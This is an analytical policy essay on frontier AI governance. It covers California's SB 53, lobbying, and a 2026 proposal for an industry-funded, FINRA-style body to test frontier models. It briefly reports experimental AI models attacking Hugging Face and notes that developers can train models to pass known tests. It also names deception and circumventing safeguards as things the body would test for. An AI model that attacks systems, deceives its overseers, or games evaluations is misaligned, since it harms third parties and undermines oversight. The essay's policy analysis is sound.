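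SB 53 could, however, make the Partnership's advice enforceable. A large developer's framework must explain how the company approaches "industry-consensus best practices". If Google firmly committed in its framework to following the Partnership's advice on outside testing, California could punish Google for ignoring it. The Partnership would have to persuade Google to make that commitment, but it would not need any new powers.

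The Partnership may also have helped officials in less visible ways. In 2024 it compared the documentation requirements in eight policy frameworks for large models. Legislators could use the comparison to avoid requiring two incompatible reports on the same model, though it does not settle how strict a law should be.

### Do voluntary promises prepare the law or soften it?

SB 53 itself contains the best evidence that voluntary work shapes the content of law. The California Legislature found that the major developers had already made safety frameworks "an industry best practice", but some did not report consistently or fully enough. It therefore made the practice compulsory. It also let developers meet the new reporting duty through the model cards they already published.

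Existing practice probably also made the law easier to defend, because a company cannot easily claim that publishing a safety framework is impossible when its competitors have done so. Anthropic, which already had a framework, supported the bill. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) defends this approach on the grounds that developers hold much of the technical expertise, so the state can let them design their own safety practices, require them to disclose the evidence, and then check it.

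Rodrigo Ochigame had made the opposite claim, that companies promote voluntary ethics to avoid strict laws. The changes to SB 53 offer some support. The legislature dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and raised the revenue threshold for developers covered by the bill from $100 million to $500 million.

The committee wrote that legislators had narrowed the bill to address opponents' concerns. Winshell (2025) likewise reported in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* that technology industry lobbying had weakened the bill. Its critics included the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and several trade associations.

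This is strong evidence that lobbying softened the law, but much weaker evidence that voluntary promises did. Companies would have lobbied against audits even if they had never made promises at the White House. When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he objected to the bill's scope and evidence, and wrote that "safety protocols must be adopted". A record of a legislator dropping the audits because companies had already promised outside testing would support Ochigame's claim much better.

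The promises may still have influenced which duties survived. Legislators could require companies to publish frameworks without asking the leading developers to do much that was new. Independent audits and a ban on releasing dangerous models would have burdened those companies more, and the final law included neither. Voluntary safety work therefore seems to have helped California legislate quickly on disclosure, but helped it much less in imposing duties that companies resisted.

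## Would an industry-funded standards body have more power over AI companies?

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed a new American body to test the most powerful AI models. AI companies would pay most of its costs, but it could eventually keep a model off the US market, which the Partnership cannot do. In its first, voluntary phase, companies could ignore it almost as easily as they can ignore the Partnership. By late September, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were planning a version without government supervision.

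### The plan

Hassabis published his plan on 14 July in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. He argued that a commercial and geopolitical race was pushing AI ahead of anyone's understanding of it. He wanted the United States to set up a standards body like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the private organisation that polices American stockbrokers.

The body would first choose benchmarks, or standard tests of ability. Models that scored above certain thresholds would count as "frontier-class", and weaker models from startups or universities would be exempt. Developers would share each new frontier model with the body up to 30 days before release. Its staff would test whether the model could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and look for signs of deception or attempts to get around safeguards. Federal agencies and the US national laboratories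 would help where national security was at stake.

Developers would take part voluntarily at first. Hassabis wrote that formalisation "could quickly follow" once the tests had proved "effective and robust". A frontier model would then have to pass them before its developer could release it in the United States. The same rule could apply to foreign models and to open ones, which anyone can download. The body might also coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers if the danger became serious enough.

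Hassabis's plan was for companies to submit models "up to 30 days" before release, which sets no minimum. A company could submit a model two days before launch and still follow the plan. Kahn (2026), in *A FINRA for AI*, wrote instead that companies would submit models at least 30 days before release.

The body would also consult the companies when developing its first tests. A company that knows the questions in advance can train a model to answer them safely without making it safer in general. Hassabis recognised this problem and wanted the body to gain enough expertise to write its own secret tests, but he did not say how long that would take.

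Companies had a practical reason to want a regulator. In June the US government used an export-control order to freeze Anthropic's most powerful models, and Anthropic spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release without any established procedure, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). Hassabis told Axios that the episode was "a bit of a wake-up call" and that he hoped the new body would be working before the end of the year.

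### Who would have a vote?

In his essay, Hassabis mentioned board seats for independent technical experts and for representatives of open-source AI. He told Axios that independent members would form a majority, and that industry and government would also have seats. He did not explain who would appoint the independent members or how many votes it would take to fail a model.

Hassabis did not reserve a seat for civil society groups. An ACLU lawyer might qualify as independent, but Hassabis was thinking of people like winners of the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science. The ACLU has a seat on the Partnership's board, so civil society could have a smaller formal role in the new body than in the Partnership, even though the new body's decisions might matter much more.

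Another version of the idea would give these groups a little more say. Mark Thomas, a law graduate who had proposed a FINRA for AI in April, suggested that a committee including civil society representatives could choose the first independent directors. In *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, Thomas (2026) also thought that directors needed judgment and skill at adversarial oversight more than scientific prizes, a description that would fit an experienced rights lawyer fairly well.

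### Where FINRA gets its power

FINRA is a self-regulatory organisation, a private body that makes and enforces rules for the industry that pays for it. That description could also fit the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme, but FINRA has three advantages that Responsible Care lacked.

1. **Compulsory membership.** American law requires almost every firm that trades securities for the public to belong.
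2. **Penalties.** FINRA can inspect its members and fine them. It can also expel them, as the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, pointed out in a discussion of the model. Because membership is compulsory, a firm that FINRA expels generally loses its right to do business with the public.
3. **A public supervisor.** The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, reviews FINRA's rules and can change them. A firm can appeal against a FINRA decision to the SEC and then to a federal court.

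These powers support one another. A stockbroker cannot resign from FINRA to avoid a fine without giving up the business, whereas Baidu could have avoided a demand from the Partnership by leaving. The SEC can also step in if FINRA's members write rules that are too lenient on themselves. Thomas noted that Congress had used similar arrangements for futures trading, the electricity grid and horse racing.

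During its voluntary phase, Hassabis's proposed standards body would not compel companies to join or penalize them. It might have a federal supervisor, but the supervisor could do little to enforce voluntary rules.

In the compulsory phase, every developer that wanted to release a frontier model to American customers would have to pass safety tests, whether or not it had joined or paid anything. Suppose a new model would earn its developer $10 million a day. A $5 million fine for skipping a safety test would equal half a day's income, so the developer might choose to pay it. If it could not release the model until the tests were complete, a month's delay would cost it $300 million, and it would have a strong reason to take the tests seriously.

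But Hassabis did not mention fines, expulsion or any other penalty. It is unclear what the body could do to a company that passed the tests and then hid a dangerous flaw it found later. Thomas called enforcement "the least developed component" of the proposals for this kind of supervised body. He wanted inspectors to examine how companies train models and monitor them after release, and the federal supervisor to punish major violations with large fines or suspensions.

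The table compares the Partnership with the body Hassabis described.

| | Partnership on AI | New body while voluntary | New body once compulsory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | Companies (53% in 2025) and philanthropic donors | Mostly AI companies | Mostly AI companies |
| Who votes | Equal numbers of company and nonprofit directors | A majority of independent members, with industry, government and open-source representatives | Probably the same board |
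| What it can demand | Annual payments from member companies, but no change in conduct | Nothing, though it can ask for models before release | A pass before a frontier model's US release |
| What a breach costs | Perhaps some embarrassment | Perhaps some embarrassment | No US release; Hassabis named no other penalty |
| Whether a company can leave | Yes, at little cost | Yes, at little cost | Only by keeping its frontier models off the US market |

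Even in the voluntary phase, the body, unlike the Partnership, would have engineers who test models themselves. They might find that a company's safety claims were wrong, and a public report of this could worry customers and attract regulators.

Hassabis did not say whether the body would publish its results. His employer, Google, had already proposed a similar organisation in *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (June 2026). Under that proposal, independent auditors would check developers' safety procedures every year and send their final reports to the organisation in confidence. Companies could respond to the findings before the auditors finished a report.

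The organisation would have good reason to keep some audit findings secret, since a detailed account of how to make a model design a weapon would be dangerous. But a hospital choosing a chatbot could not act on an audit it never saw. The organisation could publish whether each company had passed and withhold the technical details.

### Support from the companies

Hassabis's plan quickly won support from people who might have been expected to resist it. Kahn reported endorsements from Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and from Mustafa Suleyman, the Partnership's former co-chair, who now runs Microsoft's AI division. Sam Altman of OpenAI called it "thoughtful", and Elon Musk thought it was a good starting point for discussion. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Trump who generally opposes regulating technology, preferred it to direct government regulation.

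This support makes it more likely that companies would submit their models, but it does not show that they would accept a compulsory test. Companies can praise the plan without committing to anything, and they would be free to ignore the results in its first phase. Their support for a bill that could stop their own releases would be much better evidence.

According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants something stricter, a federal agency that could block dangerous models from the agency's first day, much as the Federal Aviation Administration can ground aircraft. His position is evidence against the suspicion that every AI company wants an industry body to avoid government control. It also shows that the voluntary phase is a choice. Hassabis justified that choice by the need to prove that the tests work.

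### Can companies pay for their own regulator?

Carmi Levy, a technology analyst whom Kahn quoted, called the plan a "self-serving roadmap". Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, three policy experts at the Council on Foreign Relations and the Brookings Institution, objected in more detail in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*. They thought a FINRA-style body could be a reasonable answer, but compared its funding to that of credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Companies that sold bonds paid the agencies to judge how safe those bonds were, so an agency that gave harsh ratings risked losing customers to a more lenient competitor.

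The comparison fits the voluntary phase better than the compulsory one. If an AI company could choose whether to submit a model, it could threaten to withdraw the model and its money after a harsh report. Once a pass from a single body became compulsory, the company could not look for a more lenient examiner, but it could still try to influence the body's rules, budget and choice of directors.

The main protection against this in Hassabis's proposal is an independent majority on the board. FINRA already has one, with twelve public members and ten from the industry, so its record gives some idea of how well this works. Kahn collected several complaints about that record. Brad Bennett, a former head of enforcement at FINRA, said its fines were so low that some large firms found it cheaper to pay them than to obey the rules. Senator Elizabeth Warren has repeatedly accused FINRA of favouring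 the firms that fund it over the investors it should protect.

In the first year that FINRA could label high-risk firms as "restricted", it labeled none, although SLCG Economic Consulting thought at least thirteen deserved it. SLCG advises law firms on securities cases, so it may be inclined to find fault with brokers. It also relied on public information, and FINRA may have known more. Even so, FINRA should explain why it labeled no firm that year.

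These complaints show that an independent majority is not enough to guarantee strict enforcement. Nguyen and colleagues also warned of "composition drift", in which public members develop their own conflicts of interest and the board gradually loses sight of the public's priorities. The complaints don't prove that industry funding made FINRA lenient, because government agencies with public budgets can be lenient too. A fair test would compare FINRA with an agency that does similar work.

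Changing how the money reaches the standards body could help more than adding another independent director. Nguyen and colleagues wanted the people who decide what "safe" and "tested" mean to receive no money from AI companies. The companies would instead pay for shared testing equipment, perhaps through the engineering consortium MLCommons. Thomas preferred a charge on the firms that supply computing power, which would pass the cost on to their customers. Congress would set minimum and maximum rates.

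Under either arrangement, an AI company could not punish the body for an unwelcome decision by cutting its donation, as it can with the Partnership.

Thomas conceded that Congress could, in theory, collect money from the industry and give it to an ordinary government agency instead, but he doubted that it would let civil servants earn the roughly $1 million a year that leading AI engineers can command. If he is right, a private body could afford people who understand the models better than an agency's staff would. The case for industry self-regulation therefore depends partly on Congress's reluctance to pay public employees well, which Congress could change.

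### What civil society groups want instead

In *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) set out minimum requirements for any federal system. ARI accepted that developers' expertise should inform the rules but opposed letting developers write them alone. It complained that developers had gone back on safety commitments over the past year. It insisted that standards be mandatory, enforceable and "ultimately set by government authority".

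Hassabis's voluntary phase would fail the second test. His compulsory phase might pass it if a federal supervisor could rewrite the body's standards, as the SEC can rewrite FINRA's, but not if the supervisor could only comment on them. In an August blueprint, ARI (2026) proposed instead that the federal government hold every covered developer's published safety framework to minimum standards.

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes another plan, which would rely even less on the industry. Government agencies would sort AI models into hazard levels, as they already do with nuclear facilities, and decide which safeguards each level needed. Independent examiners would work inside the companies. This would settle who writes the rules, but the agencies would need to recruit many of the same expensive experts.

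Other critics worry more about what an industry-backed body would leave out. Tech Policy Press' *Google's AI Governance Plan Draws the Boundaries of What Counts as Harm* argued that Google was recommending rules and also helping to define what counts as an AI problem. Google's version of the body would deal with the national security risks of the most advanced models, while existing laws, with some changes, would cover most other uses of AI. Hassabis's tests have a similar focus.

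Like SB 53, the new body would therefore miss most of what Access Now campaigned against, since police facial recognition software does not need to be a frontier model. Nguyen and colleagues thought the public would not trust an organisation that ignored jobs, privacy and inequality and measured only what companies and security agencies feared. A specialised body is still defensible, because a laboratory that tests well for biological weapons may be poor at judging discrimination. But legislators would then have to deal with discrimination separately, rather than treat the new body as a complete system of AI regulation.

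### How would a voluntary test become compulsory?

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI who now leads the safety research organisation LawZero, told journalists that he understood the pragmatic argument for starting with a voluntary system. But according to Kahn, he wanted a "clear and precise roadmap" to a mandatory one and independent audits of whether companies met the standards. Hassabis said the test could become compulsory once it was effective and robust. He gave no deadline and did not say who would decide.

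A company that expected to fail could always argue that the tests needed more work, and it would often be right. Nguyen and colleagues noted that there was no settled science of assessing frontier models. Models quickly reach the top scores on existing benchmarks, and a certificate may soon be out of date because developers keep changing their systems. Hassabis suggested updating the tests about every three months. This would help, but frequent changes could also give companies a reason to say the tests were not ready. Congress could avoid an endless trial period by setting a date on which passing became compulsory unless the supervisor found a specific fault.

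Thomas thought a new law was essential to make membership compulsory and the rules binding. It would also have to create an exception to antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors. If Google, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to delay their next models, for example, a customer or a rival might accuse them of limiting competition. The slowdown Hassabis imagined could therefore be legally risky without the government's permission.

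Thomas suggested that, until Congress acted, the president could use the Defense Production Act, a law on industrial preparedness, to sponsor a voluntary agreement with antitrust protection. The government could also refuse to buy AI systems from developers that ignored the standards, much as Ford required its suppliers to have ISO 14001 certificates.

A compulsory test before release might also have missed the experimental OpenAI models that, according to California, attacked Hugging Face in July. Thomas would require models to pass safety tests even if only the developer's own staff used them, which would cover this danger much better.

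Foreign developers would be another problem. The United States could bar a Chinese company from selling a model to American businesses, but Thomas accepted that a determined individual would still find a way to use it. Kahn added that a foreign government could build a dangerous model for its own military without caring about American customers. Nguyen and colleagues warned that other governments might also object to an American industry body setting standards for everyone. Google hoped to solve this through agreements between countries to recognise one another's approvals.

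### A standards body without the government

Three days after Hassabis published his essay, Bloomberg reported that the White House was considering a proposal much like his, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop. The SEC would have supervised the new body, so it seemed possible at that point that the body would have public oversight from the start.

By September that had become less likely. A draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration, according to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026). Li Jia's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic push ahead with AI safety organisation*, a Chinese-language summary of The Information's reporting, blamed public opposition from Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. The White House then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards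 among themselves before the government did anything more.

On 15 September OpenAI said publicly that it was working with Anthropic and Google on an idea from Hassabis's proposal, according to Digital Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies intended to go ahead without government oversight. They hoped to launch the organisation, provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, by the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

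The authority would support outside testing before release, set rules for reporting safety incidents, certify auditors, and work out how companies should keep the safety promises they had already made. The working group had not decided whether the authority should test models itself or leave that to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a small government office that already tests some models. Without its own tests, the authority would lack one of the main advantages that Hassabis's body would have had over the Partnership.

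Stan noted that the companies had not set out the standards body's enforcement powers. They could give it some by contract, with each company agreeing, for example, to pay a large penalty if it released a model without the required tests. A court could then enforce the agreement. That would be much more than the Partnership asks of its members, but a company could refuse to sign or renew the contract, and the three companies could change the terms together if they all found them inconvenient.

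Certified auditors did not make up for weak penalties in the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme, and they alone probably would not do so here. Companies might still take the authority more seriously than chemical firms took that programme, because the government had recently shown it was willing to block their models. But that pressure would come from the government, and would weaken if officials decided the industry could regulate itself.

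Membership was also undecided. Li reported that Meta and many developers of open models would probably not be in the first round of evaluations. Some people in the industry feared that the authority would set standards that made it harder for open-source developers to compete. The three founders would have an obvious interest in deciding which companies the rules covered to suit themselves, so Thomas wanted a government supervisor to make that decision.

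The candidates the working group had considered for senior posts included Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state, and Arati Prabhakar, a former science adviser to President Biden. Beth Barnes, founder of the AI testing nonprofit METR, was a possible scientific adviser. The group had not yet approached some of the candidates. None of the people Li named came from a digital rights or civil liberties group.

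By early December 2026 there was no public sign that the authority had opened, although the companies' own target had not yet passed.
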